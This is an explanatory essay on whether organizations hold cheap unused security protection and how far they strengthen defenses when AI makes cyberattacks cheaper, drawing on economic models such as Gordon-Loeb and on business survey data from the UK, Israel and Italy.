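# How far and how fast organizations strengthen security when attacks become cheap

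## What does it mean to say that organizations have security slack?

Security slack is protection that an organization could add cheaply and quickly but has not added. A dental practice that keeps patient records behind a single password has slack if its software offers a second login step at no charge. A manufacturer that backs up its data every night but has never tried to restore it also has slack. Attacks have become cheaper since attackers began using AI, but the damage could stay limited if most organizations have plenty of slack and add the missing protection once attacks rise.

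A patch is a software update that removes a flaw attackers can use. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a login that requires something besides a password, such as a code or a hardware key. Basic controls are the standard measures that most security advice starts with, such as prompt patching, MFA and tested backups. A worm is malicious software that spreads between machines without human help. A botnet is a group of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely, for instance to send spam. In a ransomware attack, the attacker locks or steals data and demands payment.

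Defensive effort is the money, staff time and inconvenience an organization accepts to become harder to attack. The inconvenience can be considerable. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls working on an investment bank's security team in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm was disrupting the internet worldwide. The bank cut off its own internet access for a week while staff patched the flaw the worm exploited.

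### The claim and its four parts

The strongest version of the claim that organizations have security slack is that they are badly protected today because poor protection has cost them little. On this view, the remedies are well known and mostly cheap. So when attackers become more capable and losses rise, organizations would make the easy improvements they had put off, and losses would settle not far above where they started.

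The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko laid much of the groundwork for this idea. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he recommended antivirus software, two-factor authentication, staff training and hard-to-corrupt backups. He noted that these methods had been known for decades and could have stopped most of the damaging attacks to date. Organizations skipped them, he argued, because "cybersecurity has simply not been very important". In the essay behind the interview, he asked why nothing terrible had happened in all the years that organizations left simple tools unused. Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) excerpts that essay.

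The claim contains four statements, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. Unused protection exists.
2. It is cheap, counting staff time and disruption as well as money.
3. Organizations will adopt it when attacks rise.
4. They will adopt it in time to avoid most of the damage.

Odlyzko's case is strongest on the first. It is mixed on the second, because in the same essay he argues that the main vulnerabilities lie in people, who are "only slightly amenable to reasoning and education". On the third and fourth, he saw resources for security growing "at a measured pace" as crime moved online. That pace was tolerable while attacks also grew gradually, but it is much less reassuring if the cost of attacking falls several-fold in a year.

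Judging cheap fixes by the attacks they would have stopped is also unreliable, because attackers change their methods. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, describe what happened when UK banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card, and losses on those purchases rose much higher than the banks had forecast.

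### Measuring a response

Four quantities describe how defenders react. The examples in the table use an imaginary group of 1,000 clinics, none of which has MFA when attacks begin to rise.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of defensive effort | The percentage change in defensive effort for each one percent change in the losses expected from attacks | Expected losses rise 100% and the clinics' effort rises 30%, so the elasticity is 0.3 |
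| Response time | How long it takes, after attacks rise, for half of those who will eventually act to have acted | 600 clinics will eventually turn on MFA and the 300th does so after nine months, so the response time is nine months |
| Ceiling | The share of organizations or machines that ends up protected once the response has levelled off | 600 of 1,000 clinics end up with MFA, so the ceiling is 60% |
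| Residual loss | The loss from attacks that still occurs after the defender has responded | The clinics would lose $50 million a year without responding and lose $25 million after responding, so the residual loss is $25 million |

Suppose the clinics lost $10 million a year before attacks rose, and would lose $50 million a year afterward if they didn't respond. If their response halves that loss, they still lose $25 million a year, two and a half times as much as before. Evidence that defenders respond is therefore not enough to show that losses stay small.

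A response can also be fast but have a low ceiling. If half of the eventual adopters act within a week but only one organization in five ever acts, most organizations remain exposed. Whether response time or the ceiling matters more depends on how long the attacks last. Suppose the number of clinics still to act halves every nine months. For roughly the first eleven months, the clinics that eventually act account for most of the accumulated exposure. After that, the 400 that never act account for more. Against a worm that does its damage in days, the ceiling hardly matters, and the outcome depends on the protection already in place plus whatever defenders can add within hours.

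The claim could hold even if the elasticity is low. The first protections an organization buys usually reduce losses the most, which is an assumption of the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending. Where slack is large, a modest increase in effort could therefore prevent a lot of loss.

### Two sources of slack

Some organizations skip protection because attackers rarely bother them. For a small accounting firm that expects one serious attack in fifty years, locking down its network may not be worth the trouble. If the firm comes to expect one every five years, locking it down becomes worthwhile, so organizations like this should react when attacks rise. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that lagging organizations will probably invest more only after suffering substantial damage.

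Delaying some security spending can be sensible even for a defender that bears the whole loss from an attack. In Böhme and Moore's model, an attacker repeatedly picks the cheapest open route, out of 25, to an asset worth $1 million, and attacks only when that is profitable. The defender can pay to close any route but is unsure which ones are cheapest for the attacker. With no uncertainty, the defender closes 11 routes at the outset and no attack is profitable. With moderate uncertainty, a defender that can add protection later closes only 9 at first. It suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds and earns a return of 52.8% on its security spending. A defender that must choose all its protection at the outset closes 12 routes and suffers attacks in only 2.4% of rounds, but its return is 31.2% because it pays for defenses it does not need. When uncertainty is high, a defender that must choose at the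 outset buys no protection.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a more general case for reacting. It models a computer system as a network of routes that lead an attacker to rewards. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes, and spending on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it. The attacker's return is the reward divided by that cost. A reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system and, after each attack, shifts budget toward the routes the attacker used. After enough attacks, this defender holds the attacker's return almost as low as the best fixed defense could, even one designed with full knowledge of the system. The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move its budget freely.

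This result supports the idea that reacting can work, but not the claim about slack. The budget is fixed, so the defender only moves effort around. If attacks became ten times cheaper on every route, the attacker's return against the best fixed defense would rise tenfold. The reactive defender would still match that defense, but it would be matching a result ten times worse than before. Restoring the old return would take ten times the budget, and the theorem does not address whether anyone would pay for that.

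Both models also assume that the defender learns from attacks on itself. Neither covers bystanders, which are organizations that see attacks on others rise but have not been hit themselves. Most organizations start out as bystanders when attacks rise generally, so the overall security response depends heavily on what they do.

Other organizations have slack for reasons that more attacks do not change. One is that somebody else bears the loss. A company may barely notice that its servers have joined a botnet, because the spam goes to other people. When botnets multiply, total losses rise but the company's own losses hardly change, so it has little new reason to clean its machines. Böhme and Moore observe that botnet operators concentrate on the most irresponsible internet providers and move on only after a provider cleans up or shuts down.

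The other reason is neglect. An organization may bear the loss itself and still have nobody whose job is to check whether its software is current. More attacks elsewhere do not create that job, but a law, an insurer, a large customer or an attack on the organization itself might.

An unpatched server looks the same from outside whether its owner weighed the risk and accepted it or neglected security. When attacks on others rise, bystanders that had been weighing the risk should start to act, while neglectful ones should stay as they were until something forces them to change. Some cases fall in between. Odlyzko mentions companies with large stores of personal data that judged the risk of massive theft too small to justify strong security. They did respond to risk, but they learned only from the thefts that they had misjudged it, too late to prevent the loss.

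### What different people expect

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes the claim's basic mechanism, which it calls "thermostatic effects" and lists among the forces that dampen any advance in attackers' abilities. When attacks increase, victims improve their policies and training, and software vendors give security a higher priority, which makes later attacks harder. The page doesn't estimate how strong or fast these effects are, and it also lists reasons to expect delay. Defenders have to test updates that could interrupt their business, and the fastest attackers can pick the slowest defenders. Better security at the average organization may therefore do little for the ones attackers choose.

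One expert on the institute's panel described another way attacks can subside. Ransomware groups start using a new cheap exploit, scan the internet for vulnerable organizations, and within a couple of weeks have "used up" the victims. Attacks then fall even if no other organization has improved its security, so a drop after a spike is weak evidence that defenders responded.

Maxwell Tabarrok points out in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet attackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. Anyone who expects the next technology to upset the balance therefore has the burden of proof. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance holds because attackers must also defend themselves, so a technology that helps either attack or defense gives neither side a lasting advantage. This explanation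 fits rival states better than it fits a ransomware gang and a hospital.

Several readers replied that the long record hides what happens over shorter periods. One commenter, finm, suggested that defense may involve fixed delays. If attackers need sixty days to turn a newly published patch into a working attack and defenders need thirty days to install it, the defenders are safe. If attackers come to need only one day, defenders who still need thirty are exposed for twenty-nine. Finm was not sure the argument holds, but it shows how a delay that was harmless for decades could begin to matter. Another commenter, johnburidan, accepted that an equilibrium exists but asked how long it takes to arrive and "what mischief is caused in the meantime". This reply is more damaging to the claim about slack, because Tabarrok's evidence covers decades and the fourth part of the claim concerns months or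 a few years.

Defenders may also deserve less credit for the absence of cyber catastrophes than it seems. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* attributes that absence to three things: societies do not entrust human safety entirely to computers, only a few capable and fairly cautious actors hold the most destructive tools, and defenders can use the same techniques as attackers. Only the third has much to do with defensive effort. The second is the most worrying, according to the essay, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier.

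The case for optimism is strongest for large software makers. Some people who follow AI and security argue that Microsoft, Mozilla or the Linux Foundation could patch at ten or even a hundred times the usual pace for a limited period. That seems plausible, given their staff and their access to the same AI tools. Skeptics reply that a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Many organizations rely entirely on automatic updates and have applications that never receive any. Banks and makers of medical systems move slowly on purpose, because a faulty change can be dangerous. A single volunteer may maintain software that thousands of companies depend on. In a May 2025 assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted a roughly similar split, judging that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion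 that are more vulnerable. This suggests that many organizations will strengthen their security only to a limited extent, though those that keep up could still respond quickly.

The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. In *The Coming Hackastrophe* (2026), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts a period of perhaps a few years in which attackers can cheaply hack most software. Hanson agrees that the knowledge exists, since programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software but skipped it in the rush to market. But security has to shape a program from the beginning, so insecure programs would have to be rewritten, which takes time even with AI's help. Meanwhile, customers and firms would use less software, with fewer features. That would be a large and expensive defensive effort under the definition used here. Hanson bases his premise that flaws are much easier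 to exploit than to patch on what security experts have told him. One reader objected that AI can also watch network traffic and block intruders before they do serious damage. Another reader's firm was already preparing to keep operating with all its internet-connected PCs down for months, and was setting some machines aside offline.

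## How much should a rational defender add when attacks get cheaper?

Forecasts of how organizations will react to cheaper attacks differ widely, so a useful benchmark is an organization that knows its own risks and wants only to keep its total costs down. Economic models mostly imply that such an organization should spend more on security. Whether its losses then stay near their old level depends on how quickly the returns to that spending diminish and how attackers adjust.

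### Why cheaper attacks bring more attacks

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to attackers' need for profit. A criminal who attacks people en masse needs the average attack to be profitable, not just an occasional one. Knowing the name of someone's dog may sometimes get a criminal into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth, so criminals don't use the attack.

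In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". Spam and worms largely escape this brake because reaching twice as many people costs barely more, but it does limit attacks that require research on each victim. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Such signs are rare. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

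If the cost of each attack falls tenfold, the same attacker can break even with one success in 200, and can select targets by a sign that is only 50 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. Some people therefore become worth attacking although nothing about them has changed. But a ratio of 50 is still hard to reach, so the number of attacks need not rise tenfold. The increase depends on how many targets were just short of being profitable.

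The cost of writing attack code has a similar effect, because the attacker pays it only once, however many victims there are. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, predicts that this fixed cost leads mass attackers to use only one flaw per software version, prefer easy flaws and adopt new ones slowly. Data on a large number of real attacks supported these predictions. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarizes a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the code. At $100 per victim, code that costs $50,000 needs more than 500 victims to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, just over 50 victims are enough, and niche programs become worth attacking.

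### The Gordon-Loeb optimum

The standard model of the defender's choice comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm faces one possible attack per period, taken here to be a year. The potential loss L is the chance that an attack comes multiplied by the damage a breach would do. If the firm adds no protection, an attack succeeds with probability v, so the expected loss is vL. The firm can't influence whether the attack comes, but it can spend an amount z to make success less likely. In the first of two families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb study, the probability of success falls to

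v / (az + 1)^b

where a and b measure how productive the spending is. A high a means that the first dollars accomplish a lot, and a high b means that later dollars keep helping.

The firm minimizes the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss, z + vL/(az + 1)^b. It should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss, which happens when

az + 1 = (abvL)^(1/(b+1)).

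Substituting this into the expected-loss formula gives a residual loss proportional to L^(1/(b+1)). So if L rises k-fold, the residual loss of a firm that was already spending rises by a factor of k^(1/(b+1)). That factor doesn't depend on a, so cheap first steps reduce the firm's losses before and after the rise by the same proportion.

If a breach would cost a firm $10 million and the chance of an attack in a given year rises from 10% to 100%, L rises from $1 million to $10 million. With v = 0.5, b = 1 and a = 1/$100,000, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and the next $200,000 halves it again.

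| | Before the rise | After, with spending unchanged | After, with the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending per year | $124,000 | $124,000 | $607,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Expected loss from attacks | $224,000 | $2.24 million | $707,000 |
| Spending plus expected loss | $347,000 | $2.36 million | $1.31 million |

The firm's best response avoids about two-thirds of the loss it would otherwise suffer, but the firm still loses 3.2 times as much to attacks as before. Bringing losses back down to $224,000 would take $2.1 million a year in security spending. That is $1.5 million more than the best response, and the extra spending would prevent less than $500,000 of losses, so a rational firm accepts the higher losses.

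In this example, the elasticity of defensive effort falls from about 0.9 at the start of the rise to 0.6 at the end, and averages about 0.7 over many small steps. Dividing the total increases, 391% by 900%, gives 0.43, which is misleading for such a large jump.

The result is sensitive to b. A tenfold rise in L multiplies residual loss by 2.2 when b is 2 and by 1.8 when b is 3. Anyone who expects losses to settle close to their original level is assuming that security spending remains effective well beyond the first easy fixes, at least for firms that already spend something.

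A firm with little at stake can rationally spend nothing. If vL is only $50,000, the first dollar of spending prevents just 50 cents of loss. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the expected loss passes $100,000, so attacks could almost double without justifying any. If L rises tenfold, the firm should go from spending nothing to spending $124,000 a year. Its residual loss is then $224,000, about 4.5 times what it lost before, which is a worse multiple than the larger firm's.

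Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm already has some security staff or equipment, so getting started costs nothing extra. Many small organizations have neither. If this firm first had to pay a fixed $100,000, for instance to hire somebody, it should spend nothing until its expected loss reached $400,000, which would take an eightfold rise in attacks.

### How fast returns run out

Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas gives a much more reassuring result. In these formulas, the chance of a successful attack falls to v^(az+1), so each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. With the same a and v as before, the firm spends $179,000 when L is $1 million and $512,000 when L is $10 million, and its residual loss is $144,000 in both cases. A tenfold rise in attacks therefore adds $332,000 a year to the firm's security spending and nothing to its losses, even though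 the elasticity of spending is only about 0.5.

Two formulas from the same paper lead to different conclusions about whether the claim of cheap slack holds, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The answer depends on how quickly an organization runs out of security measures worth buying.

In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) considers protections that work independently, so their effects multiply. If one lets through half of all attacks and another lets through a third, together they let through a sixth. If a firm buys the best-value protections first, each further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk or a smaller one. Mathematicians call the resulting curve of risk against spending log-convex. The percentage shrinks steadily in Gordon and Loeb's first family of curves and never shrinks in their second, which is the limiting case.

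Lelarge proves that for every log-convex curve, the best level of spending is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without protection. Gordon and Loeb had shown this for their two families of curves. To see why it holds, let r be the firm's optimal spending divided by the expected loss that remains. At the optimum, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss. Because the curve is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a percentage of the remaining risk. The original expected loss must therefore be at least e^r times the remaining loss. Spending is then at most r/e^r of the original expected loss, a fraction that peaks at 1/e when r is 1.

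When attacks get cheaper, the best amount to spend on security is often a smaller share of what a firm stands to lose. In the worked example, that share falls from 25% to 12%, so a firm that spends only a small share is not necessarily careless.

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that the bound is not universal by constructing curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%. The construction starts from threats that a finite sum can eliminate, so each further dollar removes a growing share of what remains. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves describes a real system.

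### Where the model strains

The model has a single period, so the firm responds instantly. In the worked example, each month the firm keeps its old level of spending adds about $127,000 in expected losses. A year's delay would add $1.5 million, more than two years' worth of the spending the firm had put off.

Attacks also come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, and that security wears out unless the firm keeps paying for it. In this model, a firm that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. This strengthens the case for reacting, but the model assumes the firm can buy protection immediately and, like the earlier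 models of reactive defense, leaves out bystanders.

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that firms have no simple way to estimate the chance of an attack or their own vulnerability. But moderate errors add little to total costs, so a rough estimate is good enough as long as the firm notices when L rises. If the firm in the example believed that L had risen to $5 million when it had risen to $10 million, it would spend $400,000, and its total costs would be only about 7% above the minimum. If it missed the rise altogether, its costs would be 80% above the minimum.

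Cheaper attack tools may also make each attack more likely to succeed, which raises v instead of L. Under the second family of formulas, this can make it rational for a firm to stop spending on protection. In Gordon and Loeb's example, where L is $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, because it is already safe, or above about 0.7, because protection is too expensive for what it achieves.

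A firm can also protect itself by exposing less to attack. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi 2026) models a firm that jointly chooses how widely to use AI systems and how much to spend on securing them. For a given amount of AI, the best level of spending follows the same square-root rule as in the worked example. But where breaches are very costly and more capable AI needs broader access to the firm's data, the firm may respond to better AI by using less of it. Security budgets would not show this defensive effort, or the retreat from software that Hanson predicts.

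Finally, the firm counts only its own losses. Lelarge finds that when one firm's infection endangers others, as with botnets, firms invest less than would be best for everyone. In *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) model the US economy, with successful attacks also lowering other firms' productivity. They estimate that the subsidy that maximizes total output would raise firms' security investment by almost 11%, which is modest compared with the fivefold increase in the worked example.

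### Attackers who adjust

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the attacker makes at most one attempt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who keeps trying for as long as another attempt is worth its cost. This attacker stays away only if the chance of success per attempt is below 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from a breach. The threshold is 9.5% when an attempt costs a tenth of the gain, and it falls to 1% if attempts become ten times cheaper.

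This changes how much the firm in the worked example should spend. When an attempt costs a tenth of the attacker's gain, the firm can deter the attacker by spending about $425,000. After attempts become ten times cheaper, deterrence takes $4.9 million. If a breach would cost the firm $10 million, that is still the best choice, though it is eight times the Gordon-Loeb amount. If a breach would cost $4 million, deterrence is no longer worth the money. Partial protection isn't worth much either, because the attacker simply tries more often, so the best level of spending drops from $425,000 to zero. Ebel and Mitra stress that optimal spending can jump in this way and that it is generally well above what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends.

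A defender that can't keep attackers out can still limit how long they stay. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees that move before responding. The defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws before attackers do (prevention) and on repairing the system after a breach (response). The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker gives up if the defender's rate of finding flaws multiplied by its rate of repair reaches a threshold, which doubles when the attacker's costs halve.

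Majumdar and Chavan vary only the attacker's cost. Their units are arbitrary, and they did not fit the numbers to real attacks. The figures below come from their results and formulas.

| Attacker's cost | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Defender's extra spending | Chance of a breach | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0% | 0 |
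| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 58% | 2.0 |
| 0.125 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 73% | 2.4 |

As the attacker's cost falls from 4 to 0.6, the defender keeps increasing its spending and deters every attack, as optimists expect. Below 0.6, deterrence costs more than it is worth, so the defender cuts back on prevention, spends on faster repair instead and accepts that breaches will happen. Its total spending falls by about a third even though attacks have become cheaper, so the elasticity is negative over this range.

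At the lowest attack cost, being able to invest in faster repair as well as prevention lowers the defender's total costs from 6.6 to 4.1. But the model assumes that damage grows with the time the attacker spends inside, which fits an intruder who misuses a system for weeks better than a thief who copies a customer database in an hour.

Attackers may also adapt to the protection defenders have already bought. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026), the attacker's investment in AI makes attacks stronger and existing defenses less effective. The more the defender has installed, the more the attacker gains by learning to get around it. In the worked example, this would reduce a. If a halved while L rose tenfold, the firm should spend $800,000 instead of $607,000, and would still lose $1 million instead of $707,000.

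Bono also argues, without a formal derivation, that organizations may spend too much on defenses that only divert attackers to other organizations, and too little on sharing information about attacks. If so, some responses that look successful for one organization cause losses at another.

In Baksy and Caratelli's model, attackers also choose among firms. Medium-sized firms suffer most, because small firms offer attackers little and the largest are well defended. Doubling the efficiency with which attackers find targets almost doubles the share of firms under attack and reduces output by close to 2%. Firms can raise their security in response, but this offsets little of the increase in attacks.

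### When defenders get the same tools

In all of these models, attacking gets cheaper while the cost of defending stays the same. But AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. A program contains N flaws, and each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker can expect to have x(1 − x/N) usable ones.

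If a program has ten flaws, the attacker holds 0.9 usable flaws on average when each side finds one, and 2.5 when each finds five. The number then falls, reaching zero when both sides find all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker, but later the defender has found most of the flaws the attacker could exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. It gives some support to the view that AI will eventually make software safer, but it also implies a dangerous period before then.

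The danger during that period depends on whether defenders keep up. If attackers have found five flaws while defenders have found only one, the attackers hold 4.5 usable flaws on average, nearly twice the peak under equal effort. The model assumes a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, which ignores the delay before organizations install a patch. It also leaves out new flaws, although Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

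The later, safer phase may also be expensive to reach. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that the most capable AI systems need a lot of computing power to run. Defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. But Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, and they think this could happen if both rely on highly optimized tools.

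## How much cheap protection do organizations leave unused?

Firms can cope better with cheaper attacks if they still have a lot of effective, inexpensive protection to add. In mid-2026, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models can hack into networks on their own. Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that the agencies advised the same protection security professionals had been recommending for years, if not decades.

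### What firms have in place

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asks businesses every year which protections they use. DSIT's latest survey, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

| Share of UK businesses with each measure | All | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |
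| Two-factor login for any network or application | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certification scheme that covers five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and software updates. The last row includes firms that report having these controls but hold no certificate. The figures for all businesses mostly describe firms with fewer than ten employees, because there are so many of them.

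About three-quarters of UK businesses lack at least one basic control, as do half of medium-sized firms and 30% of large ones. The true gap may be wider, because firms report on themselves and those with a policy of prompt patching may not follow it.

The gap is also no smaller than it was five years ago. In the winter of 2020–21, 29% of businesses had controls in all five areas. The share was 20% in the 2023 survey, according to the government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024), and 21% in late 2024. Since the 2023 survey, the share has risen from 42% to 51% among medium-sized firms and from 61% to 70% among large ones. But among firms with 10 to 49 staff, the share with a formal policy on cyber risks fell from 59% to 52% in a single year.

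Lack of awareness explains only part of this. In the latest survey, 72% of businesses described security as a high priority for senior managers, but 46% of businesses that had come across government guidance did nothing in response. Among firms that had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. This fits the view that firms are badly protected because poor protection has cost them little, although DSIT warns that a survey of this size can't measure rare, very expensive attacks well.

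*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much starker figure, using a commercial database of the technology that firms have installed at each of their sites. NIST, the US standards agency, divides security into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. In 2022, only 2% of the sites had products covering all five functions, and another 10% had products covering four.

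Organizations probably leave less cheap protection unused than the 2% figure suggests. Firms count as covering the "identify" function mainly by having software for managing IT assets, which only 3.7% of firms in the database have. But a firm can list its critical assets in a spreadsheet instead, and 29% of UK businesses have some such list. Similarly, fewer than 12% of firms in the database have a disaster-recovery product, but 88% of UK businesses make backups. Hajizada and colleagues also note that the database may miss some products.

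Italian firms also spent little on security in 2016. Biancotti (2018), in *The Price of Cyber (In)Security*, estimated from a Bank of Italy survey of firms with 20 or more employees that the median firm spent €4,530 on preventing attacks that year, about 15% of one worker's annual wages. About 17% of firms spent nothing. Biancotti thought it made sense for small firms and firms in southern Italy to spend less, because they reported fewer attacks.

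### Do the missing controls work?

Italian firms that reported an attack in 2016 spent a median of €7,000 on security, while firms that reported none spent €2,630. This may be because attackers prefer large, technologically advanced firms, which also spend more, or because firms buy protection after an attack. Of the Italian firms that reported an attack, 81% strengthened their defenses as a result. Both explanations are likelier than security spending attracting attacks, but a survey that asks about attacks and protection at the same time can't show which came first.

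Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found a way around this problem using an official Israeli survey from 2020–21. Firms had to respond, and 81% did. The survey asked which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. Gandal and colleagues picked out six precautions that are relatively easy to adopt:

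- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- malware detection
- software that its maker still supports
- encryption

Only 37% of the firms studied had all six. After allowing for size, industry and internet use, these firms were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to report an incident.

To separate cause from effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms adopt more security but has no other connection with whether they suffer incidents. Their variable was whether a firm had fully implemented guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. The survey asked about a period that began no earlier than 2019, so firms had at least 18 months to act on the guidance beforehand. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, 39% of which said they had implemented it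 fully.

Allowing for the same factors, firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the controls explain that whole difference, having all six would lower a firm's chance of an incident by about 38 points (5.8 divided by 15.4). For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenues, sell online and use cloud services, the chance of an incident in a year would fall from 80% to 42%.

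That is a big improvement, but a large enough rise in attacks would cancel it. If incidents occur independently, a fall from 80% to 42% means they happen about a third as often. A threefold rise in attacks would bring the protected firm back to 80%. After a tenfold rise, it would average more than five incidents a year, compared with 16 without the protection.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. An earlier version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (2022), used the same firms but a different statistical model and only four controls. In that version, the chance of an incident fell from 69% to 21% for large firms without much of an internet presence. One of the four controls was keeping several backups, which helps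 a firm recover from an attack but does little to prevent one. This suggests the estimates partly reflect how careful a firm is in general. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual controls.

The method could also be biased in either direction. The guidance runs to more than 140 pages, and firms that implemented it had about 1.2 more of the 20 precautions than similar firms that had not. The calculation attributes the benefit of everything else those firms did to the six basic controls, which would overstate the controls' effectiveness. But some firms probably implemented the guidance because they had been attacked, which would understate it. Gandal and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but they base this on the second bias alone. They assume that firms that implemented the guidance had fewer incidents only because of the precautions they took.

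The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm's security staff had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm. The study gives good reason to think basic controls reduce incidents, but it doesn't measure how much money they save.

### The claim that certification cuts insurance claims by 92%

The UK government cites a much larger effect for Cyber Essentials. In 2024 it announced that it could now "prove" the scheme worked, because certified organizations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. If certification caused that difference, a certified firm would have to face about twelve times as many attacks to claim as often as an uncertified firm does today. That would strongly support the claim about slack.

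But certified firms are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate by early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Pye Tait Consulting found that certified and formerly certified organizations rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organizations that had never been certified. They also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Organizations this concerned about security would probably make fewer claims even without the scheme. The controls may still be a large part of why certified firms make fewer claims, but the certificate itself is a smaller part.

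The insurance complicates the comparison. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with certification. Uncertified firms don't get this policy, so they presumably bought theirs separately, perhaps with different coverage. A certified firm may also forget it has the policy, since it never had to shop for it. In DSIT's latest survey, 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had any cyber insurance, even though the respondent was the person most responsible for security.

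Differences in size probably bias the comparison in the other direction. About 31% of certified organizations have 50 or more staff, compared with 1% of all UK businesses, and larger firms report more attacks. A fair test would compare claims from firms of similar size, industry, coverage and attitude to risk. Pye Tait Consulting could not match its two survey groups in this way, and the public statements about the 92% figure mention no such adjustment.

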